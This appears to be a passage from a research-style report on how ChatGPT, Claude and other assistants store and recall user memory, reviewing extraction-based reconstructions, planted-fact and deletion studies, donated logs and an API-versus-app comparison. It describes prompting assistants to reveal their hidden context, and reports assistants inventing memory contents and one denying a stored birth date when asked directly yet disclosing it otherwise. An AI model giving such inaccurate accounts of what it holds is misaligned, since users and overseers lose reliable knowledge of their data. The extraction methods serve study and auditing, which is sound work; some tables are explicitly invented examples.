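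Staging the worrying chats is the hardest part, ethically and practically. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained reviewers assess flagged conversations and that the company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. A convincing staged chat could therefore send police to a tester's home and take reviewers' time away from real emergencies. It could also alarm a friend or relative if the tester has enrolled in Trusted Contact, which can notify a person the user has chosen (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

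OpenAI may also ban a user's other accounts, which is a serious problem for a test that needs 160 accounts. Bans would also distort the results, because the accounts with the strongest warning signs would be the most likely to be banned. Under the safeguards OpenAI announced in October, ChatGPT will also be able to end chats that show a fixation on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. A milder script would reduce these risks but might not lead to a note. Recruiting people who are actually in crisis would remove the need for acting, but asking them to send test messages during a crisis would be hard to justify.

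OpenAI could give the same model the same final message with and without a note, as it appears to have done for everyday chats, without staging anything in the live product. For outsiders to know how much the notes change the model's responses in the high-risk tests, OpenAI would need to publish the rate of safe responses under both conditions and the number of conversations.

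## Reconstructing ChatGPT's and Claude's memory by questioning them

OpenAI doesn't publish the text that memory adds to a ChatGPT conversation, but users have often got the model to repeat some of it. In 2025, several programmers and security researchers used such replies to infer how memory works in ChatGPT and Claude. They largely agree on what ChatGPT stored, but disagree on how that material reached the model.

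### Four reconstructions

An outsider can question an assistant about its memory in two ways. In a recall test, the tester asks about something from an earlier chat and compares the reply with the chat itself. In an extraction, the tester asks the model to repeat the text that comes before the current conversation, including anything the memory feature has added.

In the spring of 2025, the startup engineer Eric Hayes relied mostly on recall tests for *How ChatGPT Memory Works*. ChatGPT quoted his messages from the same day correctly, though not always in order. It also found a request from about two weeks earlier to summarize Reddit threads about headphones, but not a March chat about the cryptocurrency Solana or a February question about a document. For messages more than two weeks old, it presented summaries as quotes. It was much worse at reproducing its own past answers than his messages.

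Hayes concluded that chat-history memory had three parts: a handful of messages from the past day, a searchable store of older conversations, and "user insights." The insights were general statements about him, such as his experience with the programming language Rust, each with a time range and a confidence level. He could check ChatGPT's quotes against his own chats, but he couldn't check how it produced the insights. Saved memories were easier to test because he could see them in the settings. ChatGPT saved that he was a software engineer when he mentioned it, but it didn't save that he was a climber until he asked it to.

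The security researcher Johann Rehberger relied on extraction for Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025), published on his blog that May. He asked for an overview of the text before the conversation and then for each part in turn. ChatGPT returned six sections on memory and personalization:

- saved memories with their dates
- notes on how he liked answers written
- highlights of past topics
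- insights about him
- about 40 recent chats
- technical data about his account and device

The recent chats included all his messages but none of ChatGPT's answers. On a second account, which he had hardly used until a few weeks before, the insights section contained only "Nothing yet."

Rehberger could check much of this against what he already knew, including his name, his city, his messages and the size of his screen. He couldn't tell how often ChatGPT updated the profile or what the "confidence" labels did.

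Shlok Khemani, who advises companies on memory design, published reconstructions of ChatGPT's memory and then Claude's in September 2025. *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System* (Khemani, 2026) looks back on both. His ChatGPT profile had 16 sections and almost 4,000 tokens, an eighth of a 32,000-token context window. Getting ChatGPT to reveal it sometimes took several attempts or a different thinking mode. He could compare the profile with his past chats and his life.

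Claude worked quite differently when Khemani studied it. It started each conversation without a profile and had two tools for searching past chats, one by topic and one by date. In *Claude Memory*, the programmer Simon Willison confirmed this by asking Claude which tools it had. The app also displayed each search as it happened, so users didn't have to rely on Claude's description alone.

Manthan Gupta published another reconstruction of ChatGPT's memory in December 2025. He concluded that ChatGPT inserts summaries prepared in advance into the prompt, rather than retrieving past chats from stored vectors as Hayes had suggested.

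The best-supported finding about ChatGPT in 2025 is that it carried the user's recent messages into new chats, but not its own replies. Rehberger and Khemani both extracted this, and Hayes's recall tests also suggest it. A user who received flattering answers last week could therefore start a new chat without those answers in the context, though the messages that prompted them might still be there.

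### Search or prepared summaries

Hayes proposed vector search as a plausible way to build what he had observed. A model converts each stored message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Messages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The product also converts each new message into a vector and adds the most similar stored messages to the context. Hayes sketched one index of messages and another of conversation summaries, both limited to two weeks, and a third index of summaries for older material.

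Hayes's main evidence was that ChatGPT could find a message from a description of its content. But a model can do this without a search if the message is already in its context. He considered that possibility but rejected it because the full two-week history had not appeared in other extractions.

Rehberger's extraction contained a list of the 40 latest chats. Someone who starts three chats a day reaches 40 in about two weeks, so such a list could look like a two-week limit. Hayes doesn't say how many chats he had, but the list would also explain why ChatGPT struggled to quote its own answers.

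A tester could have distinguished between the two explanations by mentioning an invented detail in one chat and then opening 50 short chats the same day. The detail's exact wording should then be gone if ChatGPT kept only the latest 40 chats, but still available if the limit was two weeks.

Rehberger had also expected to find a search tool or a vector database, but he changed his mind when ChatGPT could not recall any of the three specific conversations he asked about from about a year earlier. Simon Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, had also guessed that ChatGPT searched past chats, but dropped the idea after reading Rehberger's post.

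Failed recall is fairly weak evidence, though. ChatGPT included Solana when Hayes asked it to list everything it remembered, but it didn't find the Solana conversation when he asked which cryptocurrency interested him. The information may have been in the context both times, and the model missed it once. A search could also have run and returned the wrong passages.

Gupta's conclusion that no retrieval takes place is harder to establish than his conclusion that ChatGPT inserts summaries. At best, an extraction shows what text is in the context at that moment, not how the software selected it. A background process could use vectors to group related chats before summarizing them, which is how Hayes suspected the insights were made. According to the written version of Khemani's talk, outside investigations like his don't rule out hidden vector infrastructure.

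Khemani says that neither ChatGPT nor Claude does the standard kind of vector search. This may be compatible with Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, which describes Claude's searches of past chats as "Retrieval-Augmented Generation." That is the general term for adding retrieved text to a model's context, and Anthropic doesn't say there whether the search uses vectors, keywords or both.

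The disagreement between Hayes and Rehberger probably comes from a mistaken inference, since they tested ChatGPT in the same spring and Rehberger's list of recent chats explains most of what Hayes saw. OpenAI's later description of a background process that synthesizes past chats also fits the profile they both found. Differences between accounts could explain why one person's extraction had sections missing from another's, but they aren't needed to explain the quotes.

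The product did change later. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT gains full chat history search for Plus and Pro users* quotes a January 16, 2026 post by Tibor Blaho, about five weeks after Gupta's, describing a new tool that searches a user's chats back to when the account was created. In TechRadar's *After today’s big memory upgrade, ChatGPT can now remember conversations*, a Plus user asked what he had been discussing a year earlier and got a detailed answer about Nicolas Winding Refn's films. Rehberger's questions about year-old chats might well have worked by then. Gupta may have been right about his own account in December, unless OpenAI had already given the tool to some users.

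### When a model describes its own context

All these reconstructions depend to some extent on what a model generates when someone asks about its context. The model can copy the context accurately, but it can also produce something that merely looks right. In Rehberger's overview, ChatGPT listed "3 memory-wipe events" under saved memories, though no such events had occurred. Rehberger thinks ChatGPT inferred them from recent chats in which he had discussed memory. ChatGPT sometimes also moved items from other sections into the saved list. He could check the saved list against his settings, but in 2025 the settings had no equivalent page for the rest of the profile.

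A model's account of how its memory works is even less reliable than its account of what the memory contains, because the model receives the assembled context but normally has no access to the software that selected it. ChatGPT told Hayes that saved memories used embeddings (the vectors described above) and a flag for contradictions. He had seen it refuse to save two contradictory facts, but noted that a system could do this without embeddings.

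In *Field Notes from working with a Semi-Amnesiac Oracle*, the interface designer j0lian inferred a hidden retrieval system partly from ChatGPT's own mention of "latent associative reactivation," a technical-sounding phrase that ChatGPT could easily have made up. The better evidence was that ChatGPT recalled some details only after a related hint. Retrieval could cause this, but ChatGPT could also have missed a passage that was in the context all along until the hint made it easier to find.

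Even an accurate extraction can contain false information. Khemani's profile listed trips to Thailand and Turkey on overlapping dates in 2025. He had discussed both countries with ChatGPT while choosing between them, but he went to Thailand and has never been to Turkey. He attributes the mistake to the profile. The model could also have introduced it while repeating the profile, though this is less likely if the same entry appears in several extractions.

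Repeating an extraction catches random mistakes, but the same context can lead a model to invent the same thing each time. Comparing accounts with different histories is a stronger check. On both of Rehberger's accounts, the five most recent chats had start times down to the second, while older ones had them only to the hour. A model is unlikely to have invented this odd detail twice. The technical data he extracted was also specific enough to check against the device, including the dimensions of the browser window.

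None of these checks can show that an extraction is complete. When Hayes asked ChatGPT for everything it remembered, ChatGPT left out some of his edgier questions, including one about Saddam Hussein. An item missing from the reply may be absent from memory, or the model may have omitted it.

A tester can plant a fact to test memory without asking the model about it. For example, the tester might mention in one chat that an invented colleague uses locker 48213, then ask for the number in another. If ChatGPT gives the right number, it almost certainly carried the information over, because the chance of guessing a random five-digit number is one in 100,000. As a control, the tester can ask the same question on an account that never received the fact. A correct answer doesn't show whether the number came from a saved memory, the profile, the recent messages or a search. Checking the saved list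 can rule out a saved memory, the most obvious source.

A tester can sometimes detect memory without planting a fact. Willison asked ChatGPT to put his dog in a pelican costume, and the image included a sign for Half Moon Bay, where he lives. He also had to repeat a test of how well a model could guess where a photo was taken, because ChatGPT had access to his location from earlier chats. A researcher who didn't notice this would have attributed the model's answer to its knowledge of geography rather than to memory.

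### A probe for truncation

Similar questions can test what happens to early messages within a single long chat. In the earlier example of a 200-turn chat with 300 tokens per turn and room for 32,000 tokens, the tester places ten markers, at turns 10, 30, 50 and on up to 190. Each marker is an invented fact about a different person, such as that the tester's cousin keeps a boat named Copper Lantern. At the end, the tester asks what the assistant knows about the cousin. "Copper Lantern" counts as exact recall, while "your cousin has a boat" shows that only the gist survived.

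The tester asks about the markers in random order, since each answer makes the chat slightly longer, and repeats the probe in 20 new chats with new markers. Memory should be off, so that a marker can't come back as a saved fact. These invented results show the share of chats with exact recall, followed by the share in which at least the gist survived:

| Marker at turn | Truncation | Poor recall of a full history | Summary of turns 1–100 |
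|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% / 0% | 40% / 50% | 5% / 70% |
| 50 | 0% / 0% | 50% / 60% | 5% / 75% |
| 90 | 0% / 0% | 65% / 75% | 10% / 80% |
| 110 | 95% / 95% | 75% / 85% | 95% / 95% |
| 190 | 95% / 95% | 95% / 95% | 95% / 95% |

A sharp drop suggests truncation. Here the drop is between turns 90 and 110, which locates the cut-off to within 20 turns, or 6,000 tokens. A second round with markers every four turns in that range would narrow it to four turns, or 1,200 tokens. The tester could then add 40 turns to the chat. If the product keeps a fixed number of tokens, the oldest surviving turn should move from 95 to 135.

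The tester has to look for the drop in each chat separately. Instructions and other additions can take up different amounts of room on different accounts, so one account might lose everything before turn 80 and another everything before turn 120. Averaging over many accounts would make these sharp cut-offs look like a gradual decline.

A decline within individual chats suggests that the messages still reach the model but that it doesn't use them reliably. Artificial Ignorance cites research by Liu and colleagues on this problem, known as "lost in the middle." Recall can be worst in the middle of a long context and better again near the start, so the decline may be less steady than the table shows.

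As a baseline, the tester sends all 200 turns to the API and asks the same questions. If both use the same model, and the API model recalls the marker from turn 10 in 95% of runs while the app never does, poor recall is unlikely to explain the app's failure.

If the assistant recalls only the gist of the early turns, the product has probably summarized them. An assistant could also guess fairly easily that a cousin who lives by the sea has something to do with boats, so the tester should ask about a few people who never came up to find out how often it guesses.

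Retrieval can also produce each of these patterns. A search limited to recent messages would produce a sharp cut-off, just as the two-week limit in Hayes's design would produce one between chats. If the search always returns five passages, more passages may rank above the older markers as the chat grows, and recall may decline gradually. An index that stores summaries would return only the gist.

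Retrieval can also hide truncation. A question about the cousin resembles the turn about the cousin, so a search might find that turn even though the product has dropped everything around it. The tester could check for this by comparing the specific question with a vague one, such as a request for all the unusual names in the conversation. Specific questions also make ordinary recall easier, so the tester should compare the same two questions in the API. A much larger difference in recall between the two questions in the app than in the API would suggest retrieval.

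### How long the findings lasted

Most of these reconstructions became out of date or incomplete within a year.

| Reconstruction | Finding | What changed | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes, spring 2025 | ChatGPT quotes messages up to about two weeks old | Full-history search, January 2026 | Eight or nine months |
| Rehberger, May 2025 | ChatGPT can't search old chats | Full-history search, January 2026 | Eight months |
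| Khemani on ChatGPT, September 2025 | New chats start with recent user messages | Full-history search added, January 2026 | Four months |
| Khemani on Claude, September 2025 | Claude has no profile or summaries | Memory summaries for Team and Enterprise accounts | Less than a day |
| Gupta, December 2025 | ChatGPT inserts summaries and does no retrieval | Full-history search, January 2026 | About five weeks |

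The findings held for at most these periods, since OpenAI may have made smaller changes in between. Khemani's post on Claude remained accurate for longer on some plans. Anthropic did not extend memory to all users, free and paid, until March 2026, according to Shannon Glennon's *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*.

Khemani said in his 2026 talk, about a month after ChatGPT's June redesign, that Claude's memory had not changed since September 2025. He described a profile of about 1,000 tokens that Claude updated every 24 hours. Anthropic's help article confirms the daily update but now calls this the legacy system, available only on Enterprise plans. Anthropic has moved other users to a new design, which it announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. In the new design, Claude saves separate topics during a conversation. Users can read and edit each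 topic in the settings, so there is less need to reconstruct the memory by questioning Claude.

The new design also changes how to run a test with planted facts. Under the legacy system, a fact could take a day to reach the summary, and deleting the chat removed it. Now the next conversation can use the fact, and deleting the chat doesn't remove it from memory unless the tester also deletes the topic.

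## Measuring what assistants store with planted facts and donated chat logs

Most of the 2025 reconstructions describe one or two accounts that belonged to the person asking the questions. Researchers have since measured memory on a larger scale in two ways. Some created accounts for invented people, gave the assistant facts about those people and checked which ones it kept. Others asked real users to donate their chat records, which for a time included the memories ChatGPT had saved.

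### Two invented people with 83 details each

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, planted facts in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They invented two personas with 83 details each, including names, addresses, illnesses, incomes and favorite foods. They instructed a language model to generate details that were plausible but rare, and so hard to guess, such as an unusual chronic illness in a young adult.

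The personas mentioned their details while using the assistants for ordinary tasks, such as drafting emails or planning expenses. Each persona had about 13 conversations of 10 to 14 turns and never asked the assistant to remember anything. In a second version, the persona pasted in a text containing the details and words like "remember," then asked for help with it, such as a summary. This imitates someone who pastes in an old email without meaning to save its contents.

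The researchers tested the assistants through their websites, using free accounts and a program that typed the messages and recorded the answers. This took about 400 hours in June and July 2026 and produced some 3,800 sessions, most of them spent questioning the assistants. The researchers dropped four other products because Meta AI and Perplexity had removed their long-term memory, Mistral's daily message limit was too low, and Grok's bot detection interfered with the testing.

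Jarin and colleagues questioned the assistants with all memory on, then after deleting the chats but keeping persistent memory (the separate store of facts), and then after deleting both. Each time, they read the product's memory page if there was one, asked what the assistant remembered in general, and asked about each planted detail separately. They also tried high-pressure requests and indirect ones, such as tasks that required a detail. They ran each experiment three times, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the answers contained the planted details.

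### What the products kept and what users could see

The table shows what share of the 83 details the researchers found after ordinary conversations, with the chats deleted but persistent memory kept. The specific-question column and Replika's total are calculated from the gaps and averages that Jarin and colleagues report.

| Product | On the memory page | General question | Specific questions | Found by any of the three |
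|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% | 39.8% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | 59.0% |
| Average | 20.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% | 48.9% |

Jarin and colleagues write in their abstract that visible memory reveals "substantially less (around 20% on average)" than the assistants store, which could mean 20% less or only 20%. In their results, visible memory showed 20.7% of the planted details, while specific questions recovered 41.9%. The abstract's figure refers to this gap of about 21 percentage points. Visible memory showed only about half as many details as the questions recovered, a larger gap than "20% less" suggests. Many of the planted details that it didn't show may never have been stored.

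The gap varied widely between products. ChatGPT's memory page showed 33 details, while specific questions recovered 59. Gemini and Copilot showed none after ordinary conversations, so every detail the questions recovered from them counts toward the gap. Claude's gap was zero because its page and its answers each contained 21 details, but these weren't all the same details, since the three methods together found 26.

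The researchers counted a detail as stored if it appeared at least once, so the totals are higher than a single round of questions would produce. ChatGPT gave the planted detail in only 35.0% of its answers to specific questions. The totals also exclude details that only indirect or pressuring requests revealed, so in that respect they are too low. For example, Copilot denied storing a persona's birth date when asked directly but disclosed it in response to another kind of request.

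The pasted texts increased the total for every product except Replika. Copilot's rose most, from 39.8% to 65.1%, and Claude's rose from 31.3% to 47.0%. A tester who pastes a transcript containing "remember this" into an account could therefore accidentally change the account's memory and the answers to later test questions.

A tester can't rely on an assistant's "saved" message, or its absence, to know whether a planted fact is in memory. Gemini acknowledged saving a detail in 82.3% of attempts, but the researchers later found only 44.6% of the details. Claude acknowledged saving in 21.2% of attempts, and the researchers later found 47.0% of the details. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first figure for each assistant counts attempts, while the second counts details found at least once.

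Stored details can also come up in tasks where nobody asks about memory. Jarin and colleagues had Gemini, with all memory on, send emails on a persona's behalf, and 59 of the 83 details appeared in at least one email. None of these details had come up in the conversation where Gemini wrote the email. This was a proof of concept with prompts designed to draw the details out, so it doesn't show how often Gemini would include them in ordinary use.

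### What remained after deletion

Jarin and colleagues then deleted persistent memory as well, waited 48 hours and asked again. The next table gives the share of answers to specific questions that contained the planted detail, before and after this step. They had already deleted the chats when they collected the "before" answers. Replika's "before" figures are again calculated from the averages.

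| Product | Ordinary conversation: before | After | Pasted text: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |

The researchers conclude that deletion is unreliable in all five products. The evidence is strongest for ChatGPT, which still gave the right detail in more than a quarter of its answers. Those details included a persona's ulcerative colitis and the approval of an H-1B work visa, both of which would be hard to guess.

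The evidence is much weaker for Claude after ordinary conversations. With 83 details, two personas and three repetitions, each percentage should represent about 500 answers, so 0.6% is only about three. GPT-4.1 agreed with human raters on 99% of a sample of 500 answers, but a 1% error rate could produce three apparent leaks by itself. The 5.0% after pasted text is harder to explain this way.

Some correct answers may also be lucky guesses. The researchers used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to check that the planted details were improbable, but this doesn't show how often a current assistant would guess them. Marital status has only a few likely values, and an assistant might infer a persona's country from the account's internet connection. Jarin and colleagues had a label for wrong, made-up answers but don't report how common these were. That rate would have given some idea of how often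 the assistants guess.

Control accounts that never received the details would measure guessing directly, but Jarin and colleagues report none. If a control account gave the right answer with probability $g$ and the tested account did so with probability $r$, the share due to memory would be roughly

$$\frac{r - g}{1 - g},$$

assuming that the assistant guesses equally well whenever memory fails. If control accounts were right 4% of the time, for example, ChatGPT's 26.7% would fall to about 23.6%, while Claude's 0.6% would give no evidence of memory. The researchers could estimate $g$ from the data they already have by checking one persona's answers against the other persona's details, leaving out any that the two share.

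Deleting Copilot's persistent memory hardly changed its answers after ordinary conversations, but removed almost everything after text had been pasted in. Copilot's deletion controls may work inconsistently. But with only two personas, one failed deletion or a change to the product between the two tests could also have caused much of the difference.

Another odd result is a reason for caution about small differences. When the researchers asked indirectly by setting a task, answers across all five products included the right detail 20.0% of the time with all memory on, and 24.5% after the researchers had deleted the chats. Deleting chats shouldn't improve recall. The increase may be ordinary variation between runs, or the questioning may have added to memory, since an assistant that repeats a persona's illness in an answer might save it again.

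The 48-hour wait may have been too short. OpenAI warns that deletions don't take effect immediately, and that it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. This doesn't necessarily mean ChatGPT can use those logs in its answers. Repeating the questions after a month would help distinguish slow deletion from failed deletion.

Deletion may also have been incomplete. OpenAI tells users to remove the information from every source, including the memory summary and archived chats. Jarin and colleagues describe deleting ChatGPT's chats and saved memories, but not the summary, which OpenAI was just introducing. Gemini's option to delete all memories was unavailable, so they deleted the account's activity instead. They describe no deletion steps for Replika.

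An assistant's failure to reveal a detail doesn't prove the detail was deleted either. After ordinary conversations, Gemini revealed no planted details when asked specific questions, but it did in 2.9% of its answers to indirect or pressuring requests. Ramesh (2026) examined this in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, using a memory system built onto Gemma 3, an open model, in which each stored entry could be traced to the exchange it came from. When Ramesh excluded an exchange's entries, the model disclosed fewer of the deleted answers than when it was told to forget them. An attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never contained the exchange, possibly because the exchange had already influenced other entries.

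The results for Claude are partly out of date because Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude would no longer save information about sensitive subjects, such as health or beliefs, unless the user turned this on. Repeating the test with the default settings should now recover fewer health details.

### Donated logs

FORGETMENOT's invented people discussed 83 personal details in about 13 conversations, which few real users would do. Donated chat logs show what ChatGPT saved during everyday use. According to Jarin and colleagues, one such study found that users did not initiate 96% of ChatGPT's memory entries.

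In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed chats donated by 80 people, mostly from Europe and the United States, who had requested their data from OpenAI under European privacy law. At the time, ChatGPT saved a memory by sending its text to an internal tool called "bio." The exported data recorded this, so the researchers could read each entry and trace it to the user message that triggered it.

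They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the donors. Only 84, or 4%, followed a message containing an explicit request such as "remember" or "add to memory."

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same proportion in a larger study that September. They used chats that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated in February 2026. Of 7,051 memory updates across 766 users, 95.36% were automatic and the rest followed a user's command.

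Both studies used keywords to identify commands. Zaman and Hoque also searched for phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and allowed for misspellings. Keyword searches can miss a request such as "Call me Sam from now on," and might mistake "I want to save money" for a command. But even if Zaman and Hoque missed as many commands as they found, more than 90% of the updates would still be automatic. They say that so many automatic updates conflict with OpenAI's description of memory as user-controlled, though OpenAI also said in its FAQ that ChatGPT could save details without being asked.

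Automatic saving was still fairly rare. The 7,051 updates came from at most 7,051 of the study's 179,057 conversations, or about 4%. This figure covers only the saved list, because the "bio" records don't show what ChatGPT derived from past chats in the background.

The logs also let researchers compare each memory with what the user had written. Dash and colleagues say that 84% of memories are directly grounded in the user's words. This figure measures word overlap with the user's full history, and it falls to 47% when they compare a memory with only the message that triggered it. Some of this difference is inevitable because a longer history contains more words.

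Their assessment of meaning is more informative. Given the full history, GPT-4o rated 77% of the memories as stated or paraphrased from what the user wrote, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." This is probably true, but the user hadn't said so. Some of the ratings were too low because GPT-4o didn't receive the files users had uploaded.

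Estimates of how much sensitive information ChatGPT saves are less certain. Dash and colleagues found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28% of entries, but GPT-4o's labels matched those of human raters only 74% of the time. Zaman and Hoque used another model, Llama 3.3, which found health information in 2,899 entries, or 41%. The same model gave 5,760 of the 7,051 entries a risk score that was supposed to mean they contained no personal health data, so at least 1,608 entries must have received contradictory labels. Most of the supposed health entries were about age, gender or occupation, so the model may have counted ordinary personal facts as health information.

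Zaman and Hoque also argue that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk health information, but their own figures don't support this very well. They rated 3.62% of conversations and 3.63% of memory entries as high or extreme risk, and physical symptoms made up a smaller share of the health information in memory than in the chats. These percentages may still understate how much the memories matter to users, because ChatGPT can bring a saved symptom into a new conversation months later.

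### From a stored fact to a particular answer

Suppose a user mentioned her ulcerative colitis in March and asks in June what to have for lunch. A donated log could show that ChatGPT saved the diagnosis in March, though she might have deleted the entry since. A FORGETMENOT-style test could show that ChatGPT recalls the diagnosis when someone asks about her health. Neither would show whether the model received it with the lunch question, since a question about lunch could lead to a different search than one about health.

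As with OpenAI's own scores, each success combines three steps. Leaving guesses aside,

$$P(\text{appears}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{supplied} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{supplied}).$$

Jarin and colleagues estimate only the product of the three rates (storage, retrieval and use) for their own questions. ChatGPT's 35% could mean that it stored 90% of the details, supplied half of those to the model, and the model used 78% of what it received. It could also mean that ChatGPT stored half the details and supplied 90% of those, with the model again using 78%. ChatGPT would need better retrieval in the first case and better storage in the second. *MemAudit* (2026), a memory test with synthetic users, has a similar limitation. A low score may not show whether the system failed to write the memory, the test failed to match it to the right category, or the judge misread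 it.

Donated logs can help with the first part of the formula. With ChatGPT's older memory, a researcher could have planted facts, asked about them and then exported the account's data to see which were on the saved list. If a fact was on the list but missing from the answer, the system had stored it but failed to supply or use it. This no longer seems possible with ordinary exports. Zaman and Hoque report that, as far as they know, ChatGPT's current exports leave out the memory entries, and they found no comparable records in exports from Claude or Gemini.

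## The 800-user study and attempts to simulate memory in API tests

In September 2025, Wang and colleagues published a comparison that addresses more directly how much stored material changes an assistant's answers to ordinary questions. Planted facts and donated logs show only what the assistant has stored. The researchers had 800 people enter the same prompts in their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, and sent those prompts to the same models through the API. They also tested whether simulated memory, such as an invented profile added to the API request, would make the API's answers more like those the users received.

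### Thirteen prompts on 800 accounts

The participants, 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The researchers drew them evenly from Black women, Black men, White women and White men in the United States. Participants pasted each prompt into a new chat and copied the answer into a survey. The ChatGPT users opened these chats through a link that selected GPT-4o mini, and the Gemini users were supposed to use Gemini 2.0 Flash.

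Nine of the 13 prompts asked for five recommendations each, such as five movies, haircuts, credit cards or neighborhoods in California. Two were medical questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, and two came from ETHICS, a test of moral judgment. One ETHICS prompt asked whether it was acceptable for a teacher to skip Friday's spelling test because the students had played soccer at recess.

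To measure how varied the recommendations were, the researchers took 100 answers to each prompt from each group. They counted the different options, calculated how often the five most popular ones came up, and calculated the entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of option $i$ among all 500 recommendations. $H$ is 1.61 if all 100 answers contain the same five options, and 6.21 if no option ever repeats.

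The users' answers were more varied than the API's on all nine prompts and by all three measures. In answers about companies, Patagonia appeared in 37% of the users' and 91% of the API's, and Tesla appeared in 35% and 93%.

Some of this is personalization working as intended, since people with different tastes should get different lists. Varying answers to the medical questions are more worrying because the right answer is the same for everybody. On one of these questions, answers from the users' accounts covered all four options, including at least one that the API never gave. Differences in variety were harder to judge on the ETHICS prompts, which allow only two answers.

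### Random history, retrieved history and profiles

Wang and colleagues built three simulated memories, which they call sock puppets. Two of them used WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT.

- **Random history:** The researchers drew 100 English conversations of more than four turns at random and placed them in front of the prompt as if they were the user's own.
- **Retrieved history:** They searched 478,000 English conversations for the 100 closest in meaning to the prompt and used those instead.
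- **Profile:** They combined a one-sentence description, such as a mayor who wants to improve public health in the village, with five short statements such as "I have eight grandchildren."

Profiles usually produced more varied recommendations than real users' accounts did. Both kinds of history produced less varied recommendations than the accounts.

The researchers don't explain this ranking, but a conversation about debugging code gives the model little information about someone's taste in movies, while a profile lists a job, an age or a hobby in a few lines. The 100 conversations closest to a single prompt probably also resemble each other. None of the three closely resembles the memory that Rehberger and Khemani extracted from ChatGPT in 2025, which combined a long profile with the user's recent messages. The profiles also weren't necessarily coherent, since a random combination could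 describe someone as both retired and a serving mayor.

On the medical question where the answers from users' accounts covered all four options, only the profiles produced a similar range, but a larger share of their answers were correct. The profiles therefore produced too few errors on this question, although they had produced too much variety on recommendations.

The researchers also ran 514 MMLU questions through the API with ten simulated users of each kind, leaving out retrieved history. Scores varied more between simulated users than between repeated runs without memory. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, every simulated user scored below every run without memory. The researchers didn't repeat this with real users because of the cost, so we don't know whether Gemini's app had the same drop.

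On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini with random histories gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten plain API runs. This figure needs a baseline, because ten more plain runs would also have produced some new answers. An option that the model picks 5% of the time has about a 24% chance of being absent from one set of ten runs and present in the next. The article doesn't report results for a second set of plain runs.

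Wang and colleagues also argue that the variation is large enough to completely reorder model rankings, since only 3.7 percentage points separated the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. This would happen only if memory affected the models differently, because the order would stay the same if memory lowered every score by two points. Wang and colleagues tested two models, but neither was one of the two leaders they name, so the effect on the actual ranking is unknown.

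### Equal variety, different answers

A simulated memory can produce the right amount of variety with the wrong answers. In this invented example, an assistant recommends one company to each user:

| | Users' accounts | Plain API | API with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Patagonia | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Costco | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Entropy | 1.03 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Distance from users' answers | – | 10 points | 30 points |

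The profiles match the users' entropy exactly, because entropy depends on the percentages and not on which company each one belongs to. The same is true of the other two measures in the study. The last row uses a different measure,

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|,$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of option $i$ in the two groups. It gives the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. By this measure, the plain API is much closer to the users than the API with profiles, even though its answers are less varied.

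Wang and colleagues recognize the problem. They call profiles promising if the distributions can be made to match, and suggest that other researchers use the study's field data to calibrate simulated users.

Matching the distribution would still not be enough for many purposes. If half the users are vegetarians and half the restaurant recommendations are steakhouses, it matters who gets which. Checking this requires comparing the answers from each person's account with simulated answers for the same person. The survey offered ChatGPT users 40 cents to paste in their saved memories and also asked for their custom instructions. A researcher could repeat the prompts through the API, once with each person's memories and once with a stranger's, and see which answers are closer to those from the person's account, but the study reports no such test. If the person's own memories don't produce closer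 answers, the simulation has captured little of the personalization.

In the journal version of the study, *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) also ask developers for realistic user profiles, which would make this kind of check easier.

### What else could explain the differences

The study doesn't isolate the effect of memory. The apps also had system prompts, possible access to web search and unknown sampling settings. Restaurant recommendations can also depend on the location of the user's internet connection. No group of participants used the same accounts with memory off. This matters because Wang, Baumann and colleagues later found gaps between APIs and apps even with memory off.

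ChatGPT users in the survey reported whether they had no saved memories, one or two, three or four, or at least five. If memory caused most of the variety, people with five or more should have received more varied answers than people with none. The published results don't include this comparison, which would be informative even though heavy users also differ from light users in other ways.

The accounts may also have been more personalized than usual. The instructions told ChatGPT users to make sure memory was on, and invited them to write custom instructions before the test if they had already wanted to. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, only 800 finished. Some were reluctant to log in or create an account, so those who finished may well have used chatbots more than those who dropped out.

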